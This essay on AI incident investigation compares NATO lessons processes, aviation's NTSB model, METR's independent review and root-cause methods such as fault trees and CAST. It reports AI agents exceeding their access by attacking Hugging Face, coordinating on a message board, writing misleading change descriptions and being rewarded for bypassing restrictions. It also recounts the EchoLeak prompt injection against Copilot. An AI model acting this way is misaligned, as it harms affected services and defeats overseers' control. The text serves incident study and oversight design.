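Military lessons processes can be slow even though commanders can order changes. NATO JALLC concedes that the full process may be too slow during operations and exercises, and offers an abbreviated version. Its handbook opens with a remark by James Mattis, a former NATO commander, who saw no reason to send troops to be killed when a lesson from the month before could have informed their training. Software teams often work faster. In incident.io's data, the median follow-up task took seven days. But many of those tasks were presumably small repairs, while a military lesson may require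 several headquarters to rewrite a procedure and retrain their staff.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the US Senate Appropriations Committee also criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to US training and doctrine. The committee was arguing for a record defence budget and gives no measurements to support this complaint, so it is weak evidence of how slow the process is.

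NATO partly makes up for the delay by sharing information before the analysis is complete. Staff can circulate a raw observation if they make clear how reliable it is. On the fifth day, the headquarters in the invented case could warn others that the software had misfiled a medical request, even if it didn't yet know why. NATO JALLC adds that it could be dangerous to act on such information without checking it.

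Companies also publish early warnings and run the same risk. Anthropic prematurely listed its compiler bug as resolved in September 2025. A label such as "provisional" would have been easy to add and would have given customers a better idea of what the company knew.

### Competition, liability and sharing

A company that describes its failures in detail also informs its competitors and anyone who might sue it. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's admission that it repeatedly lost control of its agents. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that admitting less is safer.

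Unlike companies, NATO headquarters don't compete for customers. NATO JALLC tells them to weigh secrecy against a "responsibility to share", and recommends making lessons visible to other headquarters unless they are sensitive or purely local. Specialists in fields such as cyber defence have their own areas on the lessons portal.

Military staff have other reasons to keep quiet. The handbook lists common ones, including embarrassment, blame, security classification and the fear that an enemy will exploit a weakness. Some staff also think a problem isn't worth sharing until it has a solution. The requirement that every lesson identified include a remedy could encourage that belief, although NATO allows people to share observations earlier.

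Putting a lesson in the portal also does not mean that anyone will read it. Staff told to look for old lessons object that the lessons are hard to find, that they have no time, or that somebody else will point out anything important. Many also seem to believe that the job belongs to the dedicated lessons staff.

AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the portal. The AI Incident Database is open to everyone, but few of its entries record a response from the organisations involved. Companies can still learn from one another quickly. OpenAI's first public notice about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within days. OpenAI hadn't finished its analysis, but Anthropic only needed to know what kind of failure to look for.

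This example suggests that an early description of the failure matters more to other organisations than a shared remedy. The example also depended on two companies running very similar tests. A hospital that uses an AI system may not recognise its own problem in a report from a bank.

### Tracking and validation

Each NATO lesson has a status in the portal, from submission to completion, and action bodies report their progress against milestones. Commanders also report each year on how well their command runs the process. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports give no owners or deadlines for unfinished remedies, so outsiders can't follow their progress. The comparison is a little unfair, since NATO's tracking is on a classified network and the companies may have good internal trackers.

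Google tracks its action items, but its engineers still found poor follow-up across thousands of postmortems. NATO may have similar difficulties. NATO JALLC says action plans can stall because of badly written observations, roundabout procedures, or too little staff, money or training. It considers engaged leaders the best protection. A commander can use a tracker to see that the new software test is three months late, but somebody still has to find an engineer to build it.

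NATO also risks a problem that incident.io describes at software companies, where people abandon remedies they track outside their usual planning tool. Tasking authorities often need a separate tool to manage the work, and the official record goes out of date unless a portal manager copies the details into the portal.

NATO has the firmer rule on validation. Action bodies plan any check before they start work, and checks may need to be more thorough when a remedy could affect critical tasks or many people. Only about half of the safety professionals surveyed by Drupsteen and colleagues reported formal arrangements for such checks, though that figure isn't specific to software companies.

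But software companies can often test fixes better. They can replay an incident against a changed system, as Anthropic did with its monitors, or release a fix to a small share of users. The NATO command may have to wait months for another exercise, and its soldiers may write supply requests more carefully in an exercise than they would under fire. A military could test its AI systems as software companies do, by replaying its stored requests every night.

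### The AI incident programme proposed for the US Department of Defense

In 2026 the US House of Representatives proposed a process specifically for military AI. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would establish a programme to "report, track, analyze, and remediate" AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department of Defense. The programme would cover AI systems from development and testing to use in the field.

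Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, sets out the definitions in the May draft. A covered incident would include an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A covered vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect a mission, compromise integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

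These definitions are broader than the OECD's. The delayed blood request in the exercise harmed nobody, so the OECD would at most call it a hazard. Under the House draft it could count as an incident, because the same delay in a war could foreseeably kill someone. Wiley Rein objects that the draft doesn't define "harms" or make clear who would have to report.

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any level could make protected disclosures, with procedures to safeguard sensitive, proprietary and classified information. Someone who reports in good faith would be safe from adverse contract action based on "that report alone", but the word "alone" could still let the department penalise a contractor for the poor performance that its report revealed. Engineers in a blameless review have a similar worry, though a contractor could lose a whole contract.

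The Secretary of Defense would designate one official to manage reporting, tracking, analysis and remediation. This would give the department a single place to look for recurring failures and make someone responsible for acting on them. But the same official would have an interest in how serious the incidents appeared and in whether the remedies seemed to work. The draft, as Wiley Rein describes it, has no equivalent of NATO's split between recommending and deciding. The official could still create such a split by assigning analysis to one team and the choice of remedies to another.

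The programme was still a proposal in mid-November 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed the bill, with the programme in it, by 219–206 on 22 July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) gives the vote as 216–212. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran.

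The Senate may oppose the programme or be indifferent to it. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* covers the main technology provisions in the Senate committee's version, and mentions a system for deploying AI agents across the department but no incident programme. If the Senate text has none, House negotiators will have to persuade their Senate counterparts to accept the programme.

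Staff from the two chambers began working on a compromise in September. Holland & Knight, a law firm, wrote on 17 November in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that a floor vote was unlikely before December. The firm still expected the bill to become law after negotiators removed or revised various partisan House provisions. It doesn't list the AI programme among the major disputes, perhaps because everyone accepts the programme or because few negotiators have thought about it.

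A delay into 2027 is possible. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, and some influential Democrats wanted to put off the spending decisions until they took control in the new year. The bill will lapse if the current Congress ends without passing it, and the programme's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

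### When a commercial model fails inside a military system

In the invented exercise, the headquarters holds the operational records, including the hospital's request, the software's decision and the time when supply staff finally saw the request. The model's developer has the model, the training data and details of what changed between versions. The contractor controls the instructions that the software gives the model. Nobody has all the evidence, and each party may have good reasons not to hand over its share. The headquarters may be unable to release classified requests, and the developer may not want competitors to learn how it trains its models.

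The headquarters can still learn a lot by experiment. If the developer still offers the old version, staff can run the hospital's request through both versions. If only the new one repeatedly marks the request as routine, the change of model very probably caused the error. Staff can then change the wording a piece at a time, and might find that the error appears only with a certain military abbreviation for blood. They could show the developer the fault using fictitious requests that contain the abbreviation, without releasing anything secret. However, they wouldn't know why the new model misreads the abbreviation or what else it gets wrong.

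NATO's process steers the headquarters towards remedies it can order. A lesson identified needs a tasking authority with power over an action body, and a commercial developer is outside the chain of command. NATO can test each new version, delay updates or have staff read medical requests. To get the model retrained, it must ask the developer or enforce a contract. NATO's own remedies are a sensible start because they work even if nobody can explain the fault, but they leave the model unchanged for the developer's other customers, some of which may be civilian hospitals.

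A buyer therefore needs to secure the developer's help before anything goes wrong. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found weak or missing direction on matters including how to trace a model's behaviour to its origins, when to retrain it and what to do when its performance declines. Supplementary guidance filled some of the gaps. If a contract doesn't require a record of model versions, an investigator may be unable to tell which version handled the hospital's request.

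Lugo and Davis studied guidance and a hypothetical project, so they can't show how often real contracts leave these things out. A careful buyer may add them without being told to. But their results suggest that much depends on which office writes the contract.

The 2027 defence bill could give the US military more control over what it buys. According to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, both chambers' versions include a "right to repair". Contracts would by default include government purpose rights, which let the government use a contractor's technical data, and share it with other contractors, for government work. The Senate version is narrower and doesn't address how those rights would extend to commercial suppliers or subcontractors, which may well include the developer of an AI model. Even full rights might be of limited use for such a model. A mechanic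 with the right drawings can often repair an engine, but retraining a large language model also takes computing power and expertise that few organisations outside the developer have.

The proposed incident programme might reveal some of what the developer knows. If the developer were a subcontractor, an engineer there who knew about the abbreviation could make a protected disclosure. But Wiley Rein suggests that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness could lead to a report. The firm's account also mentions no power to make a developer change its model, so the official in charge of remediation might be unable to get a well-documented fault fixed.

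If the developer retrains the model, the headquarters should repeat the whole test, because training that corrects one abbreviation may change how the model handles others. The developer may then replace the model again within months. NATO JALLC advises staff to review best practices regularly in case they have become obsolete, and a lesson learned about a commercial model needs the same review whenever the model changes. The test that the analysts proposed at the start would cover part of that review, provided someone keeps adding current requests from units.

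## The case for independent investigators

NATO's analysts don't decide whether their recommendations are adopted, but they work for the same alliance as the people who decide. Advocates of independent investigation would go further and give the analysis, or at least a review of it, to people who didn't build the system and won't have to pay for the remedies.

The builders of a system may share the assumption that proved wrong. An engineer who was sure her sandbox was sealed will probably look for the fault elsewhere first. Whoever pays for the remedies also has a reason to prefer a cause that is cheap to fix.

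Anthropic found its fourth evaluation incident while gathering material for METR. This gives some support to the case for independent investigators, because preparing material for an outsider helped before METR had concluded anything. But Anthropic's own researchers revised the company's July explanation, so insiders can correct themselves too.

### How aviation divides the work

People who want independent investigation of AI incidents often point to aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the international standards for investigating accidents. Under the annex, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The investigating authority must be independent and can recommend preventive action at any stage. A state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to say what it has done or is considering,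 or why it will do nothing.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations, but it can't write safety rules or ground an aircraft. Those powers belong to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 1135 of title 49 of the US Code, the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, and give a timetable for anything it will adopt and reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB also sends recommendations to airlines and manufacturers, but section 1135 doesn't require them to answer.

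NATO also records its reasons for rejecting a lesson, but the refusal stays inside the alliance, whereas the NTSB can embarrass the FAA in public. The NTSB can also find that the FAA's rules or inspections contributed to a crash, which would be awkward if they were one agency. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully separate in 1975.

Aviation separates the people who analyse accidents from the people who decide on remedies, but it doesn't make the second group wait for the first to finish. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded aircraft with the same kind of panel the next day, and let those that passed inspection fly again before the end of the month. The NTSB published its preliminary report in February and reached its final conclusions in June 2025. Aviation is therefore a poor example for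 anyone arguing that the analysis should be finished before remedies are chosen.

The NTSB relies on the companies involved in an aviation accident to help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but its own staff do the analysis. If a company withholds documents or testimony, the NTSB can subpoena them. Outsiders who have investigated AI incidents so far have had to request information, with no power to compel it.

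### What METR wants an investigation to establish

METR published a proposal in late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal is for AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly defied its developer's or user's intentions, and to investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across four developers in a May 2026 report.

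METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants to know where the behaviour came from, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes.

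Under that last question, METR's investigators would assess remedies that the developer has already proposed, whereas the NTSB mostly proposes its own. METR wants an outsider to check the planned remedies against the cause before everybody relies on them. It isn't asking anyone to delay planning, since the question assumes that the developer is planning remedies during the investigation.

METR asks for extensive access. Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would see complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, and they would interview staff. They would run automated searches of the training data to learn, for instance, how often similar incidents had occurred during training. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, training a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts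 that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could supply the basic facts sooner.

### The investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to look at more data.

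The investigators had seven questions to answer. Six closely matched questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym tests had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI set the period to be investigated, which ran from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator rights over Artifactory, to 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

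METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It used this access to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for three people to get through. The investigators therefore relied on a model that was made by the company under investigation and had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR had secured the right to describe the general scope and terms. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of the noted redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model behind most of the attack, which an outsider would want to know when judging the cause. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others from a private report that contained more than 100.

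The table compares this arrangement with what METR had proposed.

| METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents |
| See complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and the contents of the main message board |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
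| Find out how the behaviour arose in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether planned remedies address the root causes | Out of scope |

METR and Redwood didn't assess OpenAI's remedies. OpenAI published its four-part plan on the same day as their findings, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand. OpenAI drew on their work in writing that report, so the outside analysis may have influenced the remedies, but the investigators had no chance to say whether it had influenced them enough.

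OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions did not cover the decision to let the run continue or the restart of 7 July. The investigators studied the agents but not the company, whereas an NTSB team investigating a crash would normally examine the airline's training and management as well as the aircraft.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred even its own researchers from using it. This was hard to fault as containment, but it prevented anyone from putting the model back into a similar situation and watching what it did, which METR's proposal treats as basic. OpenAI could presumably still restore a copy of the encrypted model under tight isolation to run that experiment. A developer that expects outside investigators could plan for this, much as responders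 preserved Artifactory's storage before they rebuilt it.

### Who set the terms

Some readers of METR's findings objected that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions and controlled the redactions, and it could decline to invite METR next time. A few readers wanted investigators to have access as broad as the NTSB's, required by law if companies wouldn't grant it.

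METR concedes part of this in a footnote. It relies on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders again. They write that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is honest but damaging, because a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

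The replies to the critics are reasonable but limited. OpenAI had no obligation to admit anyone. If METR had refused the terms, the public would have had to rely much more heavily on OpenAI's own account of how the agents behaved. OpenAI also supplied more transcripts when pressed. It first provided about 285, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and METR expanded and revised its findings considerably.

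Speed also had some value. METR published four weeks after the agreement, while OpenAI's analysis was still under way. By then METR had concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the tests were scored, rather than to steal answers. A full investigation following METR's model might have taken months to produce a report.

A narrow early report is most useful if a wider one follows. Otherwise the company's plan goes ahead with no outside check on the parts the early report left out, and readers may assume that the remedies were independently reviewed too. Short visits also lead to mistakes. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

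Anthropic agreed to somewhat better terms for METR's study of the four Anthropic incidents. They include access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which Anthropic describes as part of "wide-ranging access". This let METR look for a broader pattern, which it couldn't do at OpenAI. The initial eight weeks should have ended in about November, but METR doesn't seem to have published anything from that investigation yet. METR's long report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is separate, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

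### A government agency that could order remedies

An investigator with legal powers could investigate an incident without being invited. Ortega (2025), who works at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, proposed a US government agency with such powers in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*.

Under his scheme, a developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model, setting out its evidence that the model doesn't pose a serious threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds somebody using it for coaching on how to attack an electricity substation. The developer would have to tell the agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate containment.

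Analysis and remedies come in a later phase, which Ortega calls "Hardening Defenses". Once the immediate threat is over, the agency could investigate the cause, using the developer's documents and extensive access to the model. It could then order changes to safety and security procedures based on the completed root-cause analysis. The order would bind every relevant developer, including those that had no incident. Ortega expects developers to begin mitigation sooner, since their first report to the agency would describe whatever mitigation they had already carried out.

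Under Ortega's proposal, investigators would be independent of the company, but their agency would also have the power to impose remedies. He cites aviation among his precedents, but the agency looks more like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both investigates incidents at power plants and changes the rules afterwards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant.

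Giving one agency the power both to investigate incidents and to write rules would stop a company from ignoring a good recommendation. But when an incident happened under rules the agency wrote, the agency would be investigating itself, a conflict that Congress removed from aviation in 1975. The combined agency could also be slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a research programme after a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, and new fire-safety rules followed in 1980. A rule that binds a whole industry deserves more certainty than a patch to one company's server, but AI developers would replace their models many times in five years.

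Ortega restricts the scheme to national security threats from publicly released models. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the scheme as he drafted it would not have covered most of this incident. He acknowledges that developers could write the same kind of case for models they use internally. He also admits that they would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, because a vague document is hard to weaken. He suggests letting the agency review each case before release.

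### Embedded evaluators and outside auditors

The US has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which they would work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

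More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum. They wanted evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models. They said evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the developer. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

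Anthropic named its first partner on the day the letter appeared: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for evaluators' access or reporting. Accenture makes money by helping organisations adopt AI, so whether it meets the forum's condition depends on how much of that business involves Anthropic.

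The companies and the evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened within days. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't asking to approve whole reports.

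On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would bring an unusual perspective as an evaluator because it has itself been affected by an AI incident.

Two METR publications from the following weeks show how hard it is to judge independence from a contract. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under old terms that let Anthropic veto the review outright, but Anthropic redacted nothing. For its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether redactions had affected the findings. It reported that Anthropic had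 removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Access probably explains the difference. The earlier reviewers had seen only a risk report, while the later team had 11 weeks with internal data and therefore more confidential material for Anthropic to remove.

Outsiders still learned something from the November study that Anthropic hadn't told them. METR concluded that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much its AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluations, so it is only a rough guide to what those will produce.

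On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and as a first phase, so it may go further.

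Formal access is also less useful if employees are afraid to talk, because an investigator who wants to know why somebody let a test continue needs that person to answer freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

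Debate since September has focused mostly on what evaluators may see and publish, and much less on what happens to their advice. Anthropic does expect embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. They could check whether a remedy promised in August exists in December, which nobody can do from the public reports. The companies could go further by following aviation's 90-day rule and promising a written, public answer to each recommendation. They could still reject a recommendation, and explaining why would reveal few trade secrets.

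## What root-cause analysis can establish about AI behaviour

An investigator with full access to a developer's records still has to work out which failures contributed to the incident. Engineers' methods for organising that search have limits when applied to AI systems, because a trained model's behaviour depends partly on what its training rewarded, which nobody wrote down. Some ways of finding out what training rewarded take days, and others could take months. If a finding arrives after the company has chosen its remedies, it can only help to correct them.

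### Fault trees and CAST

To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists the conditions that could directly produce it, and does the same for each condition until the tree reaches faults that somebody could check or fix. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough.

In the fault tree for the retailer's refund incident, the top event is a weekend of refunds for late returns. An AND gate below it joins three conditions: the chatbot approved late returns, the refund tool paid without checking dates, and nobody noticed. The first condition has an OR gate below it, because the chatbot might have received a truncated policy, misinterpreted a complete one, or accepted a customer's false claim. Engineers call the smallest combinations of faults that produce the top event "minimal cut sets". This tree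 has three, one for each way the chatbot could go wrong. All three include the missing date check, so adding the check would block them all, while repairing the policy text would block only one.

If the faults are independent, the analyst can also estimate probabilities. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten should both fail one time in a hundred. That estimate is too low when an agent looks for weaknesses, because an agent that has beaten one safeguard will probably try to beat the next. A fault tree also includes only the faults somebody thought of. OpenAI's July patches closed one escape route, but the agents escaped through another that OpenAI hadn't known about.

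Analysts need the system's design and a list of its safeguards to build a fault tree, and they also need logs to find out which branch explains a particular incident. In *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* (2024), Simon Mylius demonstrated a quicker way to start. According to Sidhu and colleagues, he used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. These candidates are hypotheses, and analysts usually can't tell which is right from a report without logs.

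CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, covers the organisation as well as the equipment. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it on the view that accidents happen when the people and devices meant to control a hazard fail to control it, which is possible even if no part breaks. An analyst using CAST works through five steps:

1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard behind it, and set out the events without judging them.
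2. Map who or what was supposed to control the hazard, what each could do, and what information each received.
3. Work out why each of these controllers failed to prevent the loss, given what it knew at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole arrangement, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend improvements and arrange to check whether they work.

Applying the third step to OpenAI's decision to let the June run continue would require the on-call staff's account of what they thought the agents were doing and what authority they had to stop them. Server logs don't contain that, so CAST depends on interviews, procedures and records of who received which warning. CAST also doesn't estimate how much each weakness contributed, so a manager with a limited budget has to choose among the recommendations without that information.

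### A framework for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three categories:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
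- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as the task, the available tools and the information the agent came across.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the cognitive errors with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. The assistant might overlook code that already does part of the job (observation), miss that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one exists (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). They use these labels to generate hypotheses and don't claim that agents think as people do.

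To test those hypotheses, investigators need activity logs, including the model's written reasoning. They also need the system's documentation, access to the system itself, and details of each tool, such as its version, permissions and errors.

Ezell and colleagues show what public information can establish by applying the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. From public accounts, they could identify a system factor (the scaffolding caught neither the instructions nor the leak) and a contextual factor (the email). They couldn't tell whether Copilot had misidentified the hidden text as a request from the user, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Clearer labelling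 of outside text might fix the first problem but probably not the second.

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had access to the agents' reasoning. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and that none concluded the attack was part of the task. Misunderstanding is therefore an unlikely cause, and the agents' decision-making is a more likely one. Better instructions might still help, because an explicit reminder may make an agent less likely to take an action it already knows is out of bounds.

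The categories overlap. A reward that encourages the wrong goal can count as a system factor, which suggests redesigning the reward, or as a contextual one, which suggests explaining the task better. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a factor in whichever category best helps them find a correction. Analysts who follow that advice are already considering remedies while they classify causes.

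### Methods specific to trained models

The quickest way to investigate a model's behaviour is usually to read what it wrote while it worked. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions in millions of past training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the attack. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

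These trends show when the behaviour appeared, but they are weaker evidence of why. A model becomes more skilled during training, so it may begin to succeed at cheating that it would have attempted anyway. Its written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what produced an action. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that developers who penalise a model for reasoning about cheating may teach it to hide the behaviour, which would spoil the evidence for later investigators.

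The reader of a transcript can introduce errors too. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all its transcripts and found that the model often adopted the agent's viewpoint. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had written an innocent-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

Investigators can also search the training records for episodes in which bad behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library it could test but not read. The agent gained access to where the library was stored, copied the code and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site, which offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time, and was also rewarded. Such episodes show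 that the model had the chance to learn that bypassing restrictions could earn a reward, but they don't show how much of its later behaviour came from them.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Investigators rerun the model on the same task with one condition changed, and repeat the comparison often enough to rule out chance. They need the exact model, a faithful copy of the environment and somewhere safe to run both. OpenAI ran this kind of experiment when it tested its models with the software and instructions from its public products. Attacks on infrastructure dropped sharply, which is good evidence that the setup matters. However, OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result can't show which was responsible.

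The most direct way to test whether particular training episodes caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without them. Investigators keep everything else the same and compare the two models on the task. Ideally they repeat this several times, because chance differences between training runs can also change behaviour. OpenAI reports no such test. In a related test, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in accepting that a task is impossible, and found that this version's reasoning was less biased.

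A full training run is slow and expensive, so investigators may have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, and the result may not apply to the full run. A negative result can also mislead. OpenAI believes its agents' habit of leaving one another messages came from legitimate training with a collaboration tool. If so, removing every improvised message from the training data might change little, because the legitimate exercises would still teach the habit.

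### The 198 unsolved tasks

One finding in OpenAI's report looks close to proof of a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

Suppose the agents discussed N different tasks. Then 0.93N of the 198 unsolved tasks came up, along with 0.07N of the 700 that some model had solved. Dividing the first rate by the second gives:

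(0.93N ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07N ÷ 700) ≈ 47

N cancels out, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (between about 44 and 51 times, because 93% is rounded). OpenAI doesn't give N, but it can't be much more than 213, since there were only 198 unsolved tasks to discuss, so at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks came up.

An association this strong is very unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the misbehaviour, for several reasons.

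An agent stops work when it solves its task, so one that is stuck may keep going for days. Even if every agent were equally likely to look for a way out in any given hour, the stuck ones would come to dominate the board. Time spent working would then be the more immediate cause. OpenAI found that the agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Because OpenAI set those limits itself, this comparison is closer to an experiment than the one between tasks, provided the groups had similar tasks, which OpenAI doesn't report.

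People and agents tend to ask for help with problems they can't solve. An agent with an easy task could have read the board and joined the attack without mentioning its own task. The ratio of 47 therefore describes what agents discussed, and it doesn't show that agents with unsolved tasks were 47 times as likely to attack Hugging Face.

Some other feature of a task might have both made it difficult and drawn agents to the board. METR notes that ExploitGym tasks involve existing software, which often gives agents the idea of downloading other versions and so leads them to Artifactory. If the unsolved tasks required more such downloads, agents would have found the board more often while working on them, whether or not the tasks were impossible.

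An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't complete roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Some models may have reached the right answer to some of these tasks another way, since OpenAI's scoring didn't check the method.

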